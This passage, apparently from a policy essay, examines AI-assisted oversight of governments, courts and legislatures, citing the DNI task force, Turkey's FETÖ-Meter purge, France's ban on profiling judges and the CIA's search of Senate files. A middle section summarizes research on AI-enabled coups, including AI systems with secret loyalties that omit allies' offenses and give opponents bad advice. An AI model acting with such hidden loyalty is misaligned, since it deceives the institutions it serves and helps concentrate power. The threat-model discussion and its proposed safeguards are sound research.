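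The second team worked for Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. In April 2025 she set up the Director's Initiatives Group to investigate "weaponization" and root out politicization in the intelligence agencies (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community*, 2025). That July, unnamed insiders told the Washington Post that the group had asked for emails and chat logs from agencies including the CIA and the National Security Agency, so that AI tools could screen for employees who opposed Trump's agenda. The effort had not yet succeeded, according to Marcus in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*. A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the story and said her team was ending the politicization of intelligence. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025) warned that the project could lead to political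 screening of career staff.

In February 2026 Gabbard said she had wound the group down and had always meant it to be temporary. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026) cites two sources who blamed missteps, including a mistaken link between a federal security worker and the pipe bombs planted in Washington the night before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Gabbard's office denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Congress had demanded a classified report on the group's leadership and staffing by January, but her office missed the deadline.

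Most of what the public knows about these two cases comes from unnamed sources, and neither shows a working system that identified disloyal officials and got them fired. The intelligence case somewhat supports the objection that an overseer needs other people's cooperation, since Gabbard's group apparently could not get the messages it wanted.

But sometimes one cooperative agency is enough. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, gave DOGE staff access to records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that this had broken privacy law and that the agency had no credible reason for it, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The workers had sued in February 2025 and won a temporary order that June, but the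 final ruling came twenty months after they sued. By then many of the DOGE staff had left the government, and Cote had not yet decided whether to order the deletion of any data they had taken. The case did not concern AI screening, but it shows that a court can enforce a privacy law long after someone has had time to copy the records.

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey purged its armed forces with much simpler software, an Excel spreadsheet called the FETÖ-Meter. The authorities used it to look for followers of the Gülen movement, which the government blamed for the coup. A rear admiral designed it to profile all serving and retired officers, using data on their education, careers, families and personal contacts. Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* draws on interviews with exiled members of the military. The tool scored people on 97 main criteria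 and 290 sub-criteria, and the authorities dismissed more than 13,000 military personnel based on the results, according to Statewatch's *Turkey*. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Report sheds light on algorithm* notes that the state news agency put the number of people profiled at 810,000 or more.

The exiled officers are not neutral witnesses, and the government had real plotters to find. Still, the Turkish case suggests that a government can carry out a purge without accurate AI. A government willing to dismiss people because of their relatives can do it with a spreadsheet. Modern AI would mainly let it read what people write at a scale no team of analysts could manage.

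China's Communist Party openly monitors its own members. *The Iron Fist in a Digital Glove* (Zhu, 2025) describes a program called "Intelligent Party Building", under which the party manages and educates them through digital platforms. In 2022 researchers in the city of Hefei said they had built a device that could judge members' loyalty from their facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity. They later deleted the post announcing it, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*. The announcement doesn't show that the device worked, but members who believed it did would have had a reason to appear enthusiastic.

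### Leverage between branches

Branches of government already have leverage over one another. Prosecutors can investigate legislators, and legislatures can cut budgets and remove presidents. Madison wanted each branch to have the means to resist the rest. On this view, the third premise is too strong, and AI oversight would be safe as long as each branch could watch the others.

Mutual oversight would address much of the worry, but it is difficult to set up. The executive, which runs the tax office, the payroll and the police, holds most government records. AI will strengthen the executive unless the legislature and the courts can search its files as easily as it can search theirs. The traditional checks are also mostly public. A legislature must vote to remove a president, but an official can hint at what is in a judge's expense file without leaving a record. The premise is therefore more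 convincing as a ban only on private, one-sided leverage over individuals.

A branch of government can also take over an overseer that the law describes as independent. US inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from inside. Congress created the system after Watergate, and the law requires presidents to choose inspectors for their integrity and ability, without regard to party. Since January 2025, President Trump has fired at least 17 of them, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, or 19, according to Government Executive's *New Senate bill would bar administration officials* (2026). The share of vacant posts among those that need Senate confirmation was 32 percent when he took office and later rose above 70 percent.

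By January 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight new inspectors general, at least six of whom had worked in a Trump administration. The new inspector general for veterans affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now oversees. She told senators that she would stay out of investigations into matters she had worked on. Senator Tammy Duckworth has proposed a law to stop presidents from appointing their own former officials to these posts.

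Money and staff followed a similar pattern. The inspectors' offices in cabinet departments lost an average of 10 percent of their staff in the administration's first year. For 2027, the president proposed cutting the budgets of the offices at the Interior and Justice departments by 28 percent from their 2024 levels. He proposed cuts of only 2 and 6 percent for those at Health and Defense, which were led by recently confirmed Trump appointees. Congress, which has the final say on budgets, had not allowed the offices' average funding to fall since 2024.

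These figures don't prove that any new inspector general has protected the president, and a vacancy weakens an office without necessarily giving anyone control of it. But the president changed who leads the inspectorates without rewriting the law that created them or tampering with any software. AI would make such appointments more important. Human investigators may object or talk to Congress when a new boss drops a case, but if AI did most of the reading, the boss might be able to drop it just by changing an instruction.

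### Three routes to a captured overseer

The most detailed account of how AI could concentrate power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors, each of which could apply to an AI overseer.

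The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A workforce of AI systems could remove that dependence. For example, a president might insist that the government's AI prioritize his directives and check only minimally whether they are legal. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. But a leader's authority is partly legitimate, which makes it hard to specify when a system should disobey him, and a crisis can leave little time to decide.

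An AI overseer with a secret loyalty only appears to serve the institution that uses it. It could report thousands of genuine offenses but omit those committed by allies of whoever it secretly serves. Leaders of AI companies are best placed to create such a system. They could instruct their own AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into the one after. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to do this undetected in a prominent system, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research. Auditors might struggle to detect the loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the company's.

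The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. If everyone had them, rivals could keep each other in check, but rising costs and security restrictions could leave a few executives or officials with far stronger AI than anyone else, including the bodies meant to supervise them. The three factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access could use it to insert secret loyalties into AI systems, and a secretly loyal system could deliberately give its master's opponents bad advice.

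AI could also help concentrate power without a coup or an army of robots. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labor would make it easier to use those powers against political opponents, and loyal AI systems could replace the officials who might have objected. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about this in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

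Yet they want more oversight. They recommend that AI companies log how people use their systems and review the logs for suspicious patterns, with security strong enough to constrain even senior executives. They want governments to build the technical expertise to supervise AI companies, and independent auditors to check models for secret loyalties. They also propose that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which is a form of AI monitoring aimed mainly at presidents, generals and chief executives.

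Their argument therefore supports watching anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup and not letting one person or group control the overseer. It does not support shields in general. They want findings to go to several recipients, including legislators from all major parties. They admit a determined leader might remove many of these safeguards, but expect some to survive because other powerful people would defend them.

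### One model, one error

Even a loyal and honest overseer can be dangerous if every institution relies on the same model. Suppose a ministry's inspectors, the state auditor and a parliamentary committee each use AI to check the same 1,000 fraudulent contracts, and each system misses 20 percent of them. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only 8 of the 1,000, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.008. If all three use the same model in the same way, they will miss the same 200, and the second and third checks will add nothing.

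Using different suppliers may not make the errors fully independent, since models trained on similar data can miss the same things. If 50 of the contracts involve a kind of fraud that none of the models recognizes, at least those 50 will get through however many models review them.

False alarms repeat in the same way. If a model misreads Judge Marin's complicated family finances, she gets no real second opinion from another body that runs the same model. A bidder who learns how to fool the software can do so in every department in the country. The choice of model may also affect what counts as a problem. Carvao notes in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors, they are buying different policy* that an agency that changes its supplier may also change what its system flags, plays down or misses. Schneier on Security argues that AI should decentralize power and raises the concern that a dominant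 AI product, built and run by a large technology company, could spread throughout the judiciary.

Forethought describes a sole AI supplier to the government and the military as a single point of failure. A secret loyalty or a security flaw in its systems would be present wherever the state had installed them. A single model does have some advantages, because it treats similar cases alike and lets engineers correct a known error everywhere at once. But institutions are less likely to notice an error when they all use the same software.

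### What a shield can hide

The risk of concentrated power is a reason to shield institutions from AI oversight, but also a reason to limit those shields, because a body that nobody can inspect is a good place to prepare a seizure of power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that advanced AI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private groups with powerful AI. Shields mainly guard against the first, and a shield for a private group could make the second more likely.

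Conspiracies inside closed institutions used to be hard to keep secret because they needed so many people. Forethought notes that anyone building a private army today would have to employ a large workforce for a long time, and somebody would notice. If AI could design and manufacture the weapons, a company executive or a head of state might do it with almost no human help, leaving few employees who could leak the plan. Forethought therefore wants substantial government oversight of AI-enabled weapons development, and it would not trust a small group of officials to develop the weapons unsupervised either.

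Replacing staff with AI removes people who might refuse orders or reveal secrets. This makes it more dangerous to let an overseer see everything if the overseer's staff are replaced, and more dangerous to leave a shielded institution unwatched if its own staff are replaced. The second danger depends on what the institution could do in secret. A few corrupt judges could sell verdicts, but they would still need other people to enforce them. A military command with autonomous weapons, or a company with the most capable AI in the world, might not need other people's cooperation.

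## Courts

Courts are unlikely to seize power themselves, but a government that wants to break the law usually needs courts to allow it, so it has a reason to seek leverage over judges. Judges therefore have stronger legal protection than most officials. Whether that protection should also cover oversight by AI depends on its purpose.

### What judicial independence covers

Judicial independence means that nobody may order a judge to reach a particular result and only a higher court may overturn her decision. It usually also protects the deliberation before a ruling. And it protects tenure, so that a judge who rules against the government keeps her job and salary. The US Constitution, for example, lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their pay while they are in office.

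Independence does not entitle a judge to take bribes, hear a case involving a company she partly owns, or leave a case undecided for years. An inspector can look for all three without questioning her view of the law, because the evidence is in bank records, share registers and court calendars.

Patterns in judges' rulings are hard to interpret. From 2002 to 2006 Mark Ciavarella, a juvenile court judge in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, sent about a quarter of the young people who came before him to detention centers, while the state average was about one in ten. He and a fellow judge, Michael Conahan, had secretly received about $2.8 million from the builder and a co-owner of two private detention centers. Pennsylvania's supreme court later threw out thousands of juvenile convictions. A comparison of judges could have raised suspicion years earlier, but investigators needed evidence of the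 payments to distinguish Ciavarella from an honest judge who believed in strict punishment.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France has made it a crime to compare how individual judges rule. The ban followed a 2016 analysis of French asylum rulings by Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning specialist. Some judges had rejected almost every request and others very few, according to *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), a Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen.

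Some difference between judges is inevitable. Suppose 100 judges each decide 50 asylum requests, with an even chance of granting each one. Luck alone would typically leave the most generous judge with about 34 grants and the strictest with about 16. But luck does not explain why a judge would reject nearly everyone across many randomly assigned cases. Langford and Madsen considered Benesty's evidence of bias compelling.

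Benesty also helped create SupraLegem, a website where the public could run similar analyses. Judges had not responded when he sent them his findings before publication, but once they learned of the website, many emailed him and a union of administrative judges published critical articles. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, one of the site's two makers, describes it as a side project for finding tax rulings and denies that it was meant to score judges. But the union told a government inquiry that the site had ranked judges by their rulings on foreigners.

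Judges also had a statistical objection. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), France's largest judges' union, points out that figures for a presiding judge leave out the colleagues who decide cases with her, and that the panel changes at almost every hearing. Suppose Judge Marin presides over 100 asylum cases with two colleagues. She votes to grant every request, but her colleagues outvote her in 60 cases. Software that uses only the published rulings will record that she rejected 60 percent of applicants.

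In March 2019 France passed a justice reform whose Article 33 requires courts to publish their rulings online for free. It also forbids reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000 (McCann FitzGerald, *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*). Langford and Madsen describe France as the first country to explicitly ban research on individual judges' behavior.

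### Choosing a judge

Some members of parliament challenged the ban before France's Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws. They argued that better knowledge of how judges rule would make litigants more equal. The Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or help litigants choose courts and judges strategically.

If one judge grants 80 percent of asylum requests and another grants 20 percent, an applicant assigned to one of them at random has a 50 percent chance of success. If a well-informed lawyer can steer the case to the first judge, the chance rises to 80 percent. Applicants without such a lawyer may then get the stricter judge more often, because the first judge is busy with the cases that lawyers steered there.

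This concern is reasonable, but a lawyer can't steer a case with knowledge alone. The lawyer also needs some influence over which judge gets it, perhaps by filing in another district or asking the first judge to step aside, and a court can make both harder. The ban leaves the gap between 80 and 20 percent in place and only makes it harder for applicants to discover, while lawyers who appear before the same judges every week will learn about it anyway.

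Langford and Madsen object to the ban mainly on grounds of free speech. The European Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on speech to have a legitimate aim and to be necessary and proportionate. They accept that France could point to a legitimate aim, since the European Court of Human Rights allows states to protect judges from unfounded, destructive attacks. French judges had also argued that statistics under their names would push them towards the average. But Langford and Madsen consider the ban far too broad. It could apply to a scholar who traces a legal doctrine to a particular judge without using an algorithm, and five years in prison is a severe penalty for research.

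The Constitutional Council may have had a narrower rule in mind, because it described the law's aim as preventing profiling through the processing of personal data. However, it answered objections about equality and fair trials without discussing free speech, and the text of the law covers any reuse of names that has the "effect" of analyzing judges. Few researchers will want to risk prison to test the law's limits, so a rule meant to protect judges from a chilling effect may have deterred people from studying them.

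The ban also covers only names in published rulings. It gives judges little protection from a court president who compares them using the court's own records, even though a president has more influence over their careers than a law professor does.

### The French rule in 2026

French judges have since asked for more protection. Their names appear in published rulings unless they can show that this endangers their safety or privacy. According to the Union syndicale des magistrats, that exception often comes too late because search engines keep the original ruling. One judge told the union that a parent had confronted her at her son's school and practically ordered her to justify an acquittal. Several others work under their maiden names to protect their children. The union wants courts to hide every judge's name.

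In July 2025 a working group appointed by France's justice minister and chaired by Daniel Ludet almost unanimously recommended hiding the names of judges, clerks and lawyers while keeping the ban on profiling. Its *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) also proposed that legal publishers, technology companies and researchers could get fuller versions of the rulings under paid contracts.

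The report also shows that other countries handle the problem differently. In the United States, judges' names are always public, and companies sell analyses of how individual judges rule. Germany generally leaves judges' names in, but publishes only about 1 percent of its rulings. Spain publishes far more, in a format that makes mass analysis difficult. German and Spanish judges therefore get some protection from profiling without a criminal ban, but Germany's approach lets the public see very little of what courts do.

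The French government put the proposal to hide the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks into a 2026 criminal justice bill, but in June the National Assembly adopted an amendment that removed the proposal. In *Amendement N°26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that hiding names would make rulings harder to understand and reduce the transparency that the courts' authority partly depends on. They also warned that wealthy companies could build their own databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access. The working group's plan for paid access gives some support to that worry.

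The proposal's supporters still wanted it. In Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*, the Assembly's negotiator, Anne Bergantz, regretted that the proposal had been deleted and thanked her Senate counterparts for accepting the deletion so that the rest of the bill could pass. The Senate adopted the compromise text on July 9. The 2019 rule therefore survived, so the public can normally see who decided a case but may not use the names to compare judges.

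During the inquiry that preceded France's 2019 law, one judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed removing judges' names on principle. SupraLegem's co-creator told the same inquiry that names added nothing to his analysis. Researchers could still measure how much a court's judges differ without identifying them. That would reveal whether asylum decisions depend on which judge hears the case, but it would not have identified Ciavarella.

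### The week the monitoring stopped

In December 2000, the Washington office that handles administration for the US federal courts began examining how judges and their staff used the internet, without telling them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defiant Judges Bar Monitoring of Staff Net Use*. The office then wrote to chief judges about computers that had visited websites for music, pornography, stock trading or gambling, and suggested disciplining the employees responsible.

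In May 2001 a committee of judges at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, voted unanimously to disable the monitoring software. CBS News' *Judges Protest Internet Monitoring* (2001) reported that the shutdown lasted a week and affected about 10,000 court employees. It also extended to two other circuits.

Alex Kozinski, a Ninth Circuit judge born in communist Romania, said that "stuff like this makes my toes curl". In an 18-page memorandum, he argued that secret monitoring may have violated federal law, and he noted that judges often have to decide whether other people's monitoring is legal. The administrators wanted everyone in the federal courts to accept that they had no privacy on their computers. Kozinski asked whether judges should agree to that when they might later have to rule on it. His chief judge, Mary Schroeder, also doubted that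 the monitoring was legal.

Leonidas Ralph Mecham, who ran the administrative office, replied that the shutdown had put the whole judiciary's network at risk. The software also monitored it for intruders, and the courts had recently detected attempted break-ins by overseas hackers. Mecham added that as much as half of internet use on court computers might not be directly related to work. Schroeder answered that her staff had looked into every rumored breach and found nothing.

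Mecham's security argument was stronger than his figure for personal use, which was weak evidence of how well anyone was working. One of Kozinski's law clerks listened to classical music online while he worked, and a system that counts visits to music websites would record him as a problem.

In August, a committee of 14 judges proposed a compromise, according to *Federal Judges Issue Internet Use Policy for U.S. Courts* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2001). Administrators in Washington would keep control of network security and block file-sharing programs such as Napster. Individual courts would enforce the rules on personal use, and the administrators would check whether they did so properly. A notice on every screen would warn users that someone might view and record what they did, and that using the system meant consenting to this. The proposals went to the Judicial Conference,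 the 27-judge body that sets policy for the federal courts.

The compromise dealt with secrecy and local control but not with what a browsing record can reveal about a case. If a judge reads about a drug's side effects during a trial against its manufacturer, her searches are part of her deliberation. In 2001, someone would have had to go through a list of websites and guess what they meant. An AI system could match the list to her calendar and estimate which way she was leaning before she told anyone.

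### Kozinski's later record

Kozinski's later career makes him an awkward champion for opponents of monitoring. After retiring, Mecham filed an ethics complaint alleging that Kozinski had broken into the court's security system to disable software that screened for pornography, and that Schroeder and another judge had helped. Kozinski's lawyer replied that the allegations had been reviewed years before and found baseless. Kozinski was facing another complaint about sexually explicit images on his personal website, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-Court Exec Files Ethics Complaint Claiming Kozinski Disabled Anti-Porn Software*.

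In December 2017 the Washington Post reported more serious allegations against Kozinski. Several women who had worked at the Ninth Circuit accused him of sexual misconduct, including a former clerk who said he had called her into his office and shown her pornography on his computer. He apologized for making clerks uncomfortable, said he had never intended to, and retired that month. The judges handling a misconduct complaint against him then closed it because they no longer had authority over him.

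None of this proves that Kozinski opposed monitoring to hide something. The committee that switched off the software was unanimous, and the legal objection would be just as good coming from a blameless judge. But the case also shows why judges should not be the only ones who decide how closely their conduct is examined. A clerk depends on her judge for references and perhaps for her career, so she may not dare to complain. An independent record could support her if she did.

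Monitoring software would have been a poor substitute for a safe way to complain, because a log of websites can show that a judge viewed pornography at work but not that he made a clerk look at it. Investigators could use such a log to check a specific complaint without giving administrators a list of everything that every judge reads.

### Similar cases in Chinese courts

Chinese courts use software to influence rulings, for example by issuing alerts when a draft departs from similar cases. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and an algorithm selects the results. Luo found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

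The software addresses a real problem. Asylum seekers in France faced very different odds depending on the judge, and an alert might have made an extreme judge reconsider. France's ban prevents the public from measuring such differences, so an applicant would have good reason to prefer the Chinese approach, which tries to reduce them.

When judges follow wrong past rulings to avoid an alert, their new rulings join the database and make the old pattern look more established. A judge who later notices the mistake will appear to be departing from more cases. Luo reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. He argues that appeals also become less useful because the original decision already has the algorithm's authority behind it. Litigants with unusual claims can run into trouble even earlier. They told Luo that systems that sort new cases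 by keyword may reject theirs.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) argues that automated supervision also serves a political purpose, because it allows court leaders to find the cases in which they want to intervene while leaving ordinary ones to the law. Papagianneas studied two systems, in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin, that the judiciary had presented as models for other courts. He relied mainly on official reports, so his evidence shows what the designers intended better than it shows how judges use the systems.

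China's supreme court lists the kinds of cases that court leaders must supervise, including disputes that could cause protests, cases that may conflict with earlier rulings, and cases involving allegations of corruption. An alert for any of these may therefore lead to a check for bribery or to political pressure, and the judge may not be able to tell which. But courts also use software to record what their leaders do when they supervise a case, which could protect judges by making it riskier for a court president to pressure them in private.

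### When judges grade judges

Chinese courts also have people review rulings after a case is over. One court of first instance, in a suburb of a major city, reviewed 169 of its rulings between late 2020 and 2022. Most were rulings that a higher court had changed or sent back for retrial.

The higher court first gives its opinion on whether the original judge made a mistake. Three or four judges from the lower court then examine the file and write a report, a committee discusses it, and a group of senior judges called the adjudication committee confirms the grade. The grades are "not wrong", "flaw", "major flaw", "error" and "major error". The judge may defend the ruling in writing, although most do not. The parties to the case never hear about the review.

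Grades affect a judge's bonus and chances of promotion through a points system. In many urban courts, judges earn one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal. At one court, a judge loses 0.1 points for a flaw, 0.5 to 1 point for a major flaw, and 2 points for a minor error, so one minor error can cancel the credit for 200 cases.

The higher court thought that judges had made mistakes in more than 60 percent of the 169 cases. The lower court never contradicted the higher court when it found no mistake, but often did when it found one. The lower court graded 95 of the judgments (56 percent) "not wrong", including at least 28 that the higher court had criticized.

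Some of the grades are hard to reconcile. Reviewers recorded a major flaw against one judge for misspelling a litigant's name with a character that sounds the same and looks similar. The appeal court said another judge had misunderstood the legal nature of a 2 million yuan payment. He told the reviewers that he had informally checked with the high court before ruling. The reviewers decided that the two courts had interpreted the law differently, and they deducted no points.

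Reviewers are often reluctant to punish people they work with. Judges summed up the attitude as "today it's you, tomorrow it's me". Many also believed that judges who got along with colleagues and showed enthusiasm for their superiors' policies received more lenient grades, a belief that could influence them even if it were false.

These reviews have changed how judges depend on their superiors. Under the old system, a senior judge had to approve a ruling before the court issued it. This left junior judges open to pressure, but it also meant that the senior judge shared the blame for mistakes. According to official estimates, judges now issue more than 98 percent of rulings without further supervision, and they are responsible for those rulings for life. They have more freedom when they decide a case. But if a higher court later overturns the ruling, their senior colleagues decide whether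 it counts as a mistake, so judges have a reason to please those colleagues in case they need a favor later.

Detailed evidence of this kind comes from only one court and covers a little more than two years. Judges at 15 other courts, most of them urban, described similar reviews, though the grades and penalties varied.

### What automating the reviews could do

Software could remove some of the favoritism from evaluations of judges. It would give every judge the same grade for the same spelling mistake, regardless of who had been friendly at meetings. It could also read every ruling, whereas human reviewers have their own cases to decide and mostly look at rulings that a higher court has changed.

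However, the system could become much harsher if software read more of the rulings. Suppose Marin worked at this Chinese court, issued 300 rulings a year and misspelled a name in 2 percent of them. She would earn 3 points for closing the cases, but she would lose them all if the software found all six misspellings and deducted half a point for each as a major flaw. Human reviewers would probably never see most of those mistakes. A penalty that seems tolerable when reviewers examine a few dozen cases a year may become absurd when software examines every case.

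Favoritism could also survive in a different form. A model trained on the court's earlier reviews would learn from grades that may partly reflect who was popular. It might, for example, learn to give little weight to the kinds of mistakes that well-connected judges tend to make. If senior judges could still overrule the software, they would keep the power to grant exceptions, and junior judges would need those exceptions more often.

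A court could instead make the grade automatic, with no exceptions. Judges would then depend less on their superiors' goodwill, but they could no longer argue that an overturned ruling was a reasonable reading of the law. The reviewers spared at least 28 judges, and it is unclear how many deserved it. Some may have been right and the higher court wrong. In one building contract dispute, for example, an appeal judge halved the amount owed without explaining his figure, and the reviewers concluded that the original ruling had followed the law.

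Automation would work best for the parts of these reviews that need no legal judgment. Software could flag a misspelled name before the court issued the ruling, so the court could easily correct it and nobody would need to lose points.

### Undisclosed conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are a better target for AI oversight than rulings because the law usually defines them clearly. US federal judges may not hear a case if they, their spouse or their minor children own even one share in a company that is a party to it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared judges' financial disclosures with court records from 2010 to 2018 and found that 131 federal judges had broken this rule in 685 cases. Nearly one in five of the judges who reported owning shares in individual companies had heard at least one such case.

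Most of these conflicts probably did not involve bribes or attempts to make money. A judge with a small holding may have nothing to gain from a ruling, and many of the judges involved said they had not noticed the conflict. But a losing party cannot know that, and the rule exists so that nobody has to guess whether a judge's holding affected the ruling.

Since 2006, the Judicial Conference had required federal courts to use software to screen for conflicts of interest. A judge lists her financial interests, and the program compares the list with the names of the parties. Some judges told the Journal that misspellings on their lists had caused the software to miss conflicts. A simple name search can also miss a conflict when a judge owns shares in a parent company and the lawsuit names only a subsidiary with a different name.

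More capable AI could connect the two by reading company registers and remind the judge when her list is out of date. Real conflicts are rare, so its false alarms could still outnumber its correct flags.

That matters less here than in a search for corrupt officials, because the program runs before the judge starts work on the case. A clerk can check the flag in a few minutes or reassign the case, and nobody needs to accuse the judge of anything.

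Litigants could try to exploit the system to remove a judge they feared, by adding a party whose shares she owned. Courts would therefore need a person to check whether the new party belonged in the case.

The software also needs data on the finances of judges' families, the sort of information that French judges fear people will combine with their rulings. A court can limit the risk by keeping this data itself and telling outsiders only whether a conflict exists. But reporters had access to the disclosures and used them to find the 685 cases that the courts' own checks had missed. In 2022 Congress required the federal courts to put judges' financial disclosures online.

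No register lists a judge's friendships or the favors she hopes for. A search of share ownership would also have missed the payments in Luzerne County, because the two judges hid them. To find hidden payments, investigators need the power to demand financial records and testimony.

### Dividing up a court's work

The anticorruption argument is strong for money, conflicts of interest and the assignment of cases, all of which can be monitored without reading a judge's reasoning. Assignment deserves more attention than it gets, because someone who can choose the judge may not need to bribe one. Suppose a court has five judges and assigns cases at random. The chance that some judge gets at least six of a company's eight cases is about 1 in 160. Software could find such a pattern immediately, but chance alone would produce it for about six of every 1,000 companies with eight cases each, so the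 court should check how it made the assignments before suspecting anyone. Monitoring assignments would also reduce the strategic choice of judges that worried France's Constitutional Council.

Delay is fairly easy to measure because the court calendar shows how long each case has been waiting. A list of overdue cases lets parties and court managers ask about specific delays, but tying bonuses to the figures would reward rushing.

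It is hard to justify a ban on studying rulings that are already public. The French judges have a reasonable complaint about misleading statistics and harassment, but courts can correct misleading statistics by publishing better data, and criminal law can punish threats. The case for restricting comparisons of named judges is stronger when the people using those comparisons have power over the judges' careers.

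The case for excluding AI oversight is strongest for judges' drafts, notes, internal votes and research records. Software cannot easily recognize a bribe in them, and they reveal what a judge is thinking while someone can still influence her. But closing them completely would protect a judge who discussed a bribe in her messages. An investigator with specific evidence of a crime should be able to search the relevant messages with permission from a judge at another court. Letting software scan every draft for signs of corruption would expose every honest judge's thinking to catch a few corrupt judges.

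## Legislatures

Legislators' speeches and most of their votes are public, and voters need that record to decide whether to reelect them. But legislators also bargain in private, try out ideas on colleagues and gather evidence against the government. Kings and presidents have often wanted to know what legislators were planning, and the law has protected legislators from the executive for more than three centuries. The limits of that protection help show which parts of their work AI could monitor safely.

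### What legislative privilege covers

In 1629 King Charles I of England imprisoned several members of parliament for what they had said and done in the House of Commons. One of them, John Eliot, died in the Tower of London. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the courts from questioning speech, debates and other proceedings in parliament. This rule is the core of parliamentary privilege. The US Constitution has a similar rule, the Speech or Debate Clause, which forbids anyone to question members of Congress "in any other Place" about what they say in either house. US courts have extended the clause to votes, committee reports and the work of aides who help make laws.

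Legislative privilege does not cover bribery. In *United States v. Brewster* (1972), the US Supreme Court let prosecutors charge a former senator with taking bribes, because taking money is not part of making laws. But they could not use his speeches or votes as evidence, so they had to prove that he took the money in return for a promise. Suppose software finds that a senator changed sides on six shipping bills, each time within a week of a payment from a shipowner. A reporter could publish that pattern, but prosecutors could not show the votes to a jury and would need bank records or a witness to the deal.

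Privilege doesn't normally cover expenses either. In 2010, three former British members of parliament argued that the criminal courts could not try them for false expense claims. The UK's Supreme Court disagreed, and all three went to prison. Software that checks a legislator's hotel bills therefore doesn't intrude on privilege.

American judges disagree about whether the Speech or Debate Clause stops the executive from reading legislative papers or only from using them in court. In 2007, after FBI agents searched a congressman's office, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the executive may not force members to disclose such papers at all. Two other appeals courts have since held that the clause only limits how prosecutors use them. On that narrower reading, the clause alone would not stop the government from using software to read every draft in Congress, as long as prosecutors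 didn't use the drafts. But a president who knows how members plan to vote can put pressure on them without going to court.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In 2009 the US Senate's intelligence committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a building it controlled, on computers it supplied, but agreed to leave one part of the network to the staff alone. The staff kept copies there of an internal CIA review, which supported some of their findings that the agency was officially disputing. CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review.

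The committee learned of the search in January 2014, when the CIA's director, John Brennan, told its leaders. In March its chair, Dianne Feinstein, described the search in a speech to the Senate and said it might have violated the separation of powers. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, or caused others to do so. The CIA had also searched the emails of the committee's majority staff on the network by keyword and read some of them. Brennan apologized. Nobody faced charges, and a review board he had set up recommended no discipline.

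The CIA had a respectable reason to look, since it believed that classified documents were somewhere they should not have been. But an agency under investigation will often have such a reason. A keyword search finds only the messages that contain the search terms. An AI system with the same access could have summarized the committee's draft findings and worked out which senators doubted them.

### Senators' phone records

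In October 2025, Republican senators released an FBI document about lawmakers' phone records. Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, had obtained "toll records", which show the numbers a phone called and the length of each call. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a strong critic of Smith, said at least ten subpoenas to phone companies covered 20 current or former Republican members of Congress. Judges ordered the companies to keep the subpoenas secret.

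Whether a member's privilege came up depended largely on the phone company. When AT&T received a subpoena, it raised the Speech or Debate Clause and Smith's team dropped the request, according to a lawsuit described in Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026). Verizon handed over its records. Two of the numbers were Senate lines, and Grassley said that Verizon's contract required it to notify the Senate's security chief. In *Testimony of Chris Miller* (2026), the company told a Senate hearing that the law had compelled it to comply. It also conceded that it had no procedure in 2023 for spotting lawmakers' numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grassley says secret subpoenas for lawmakers’ call logs undercut congressional protections*.

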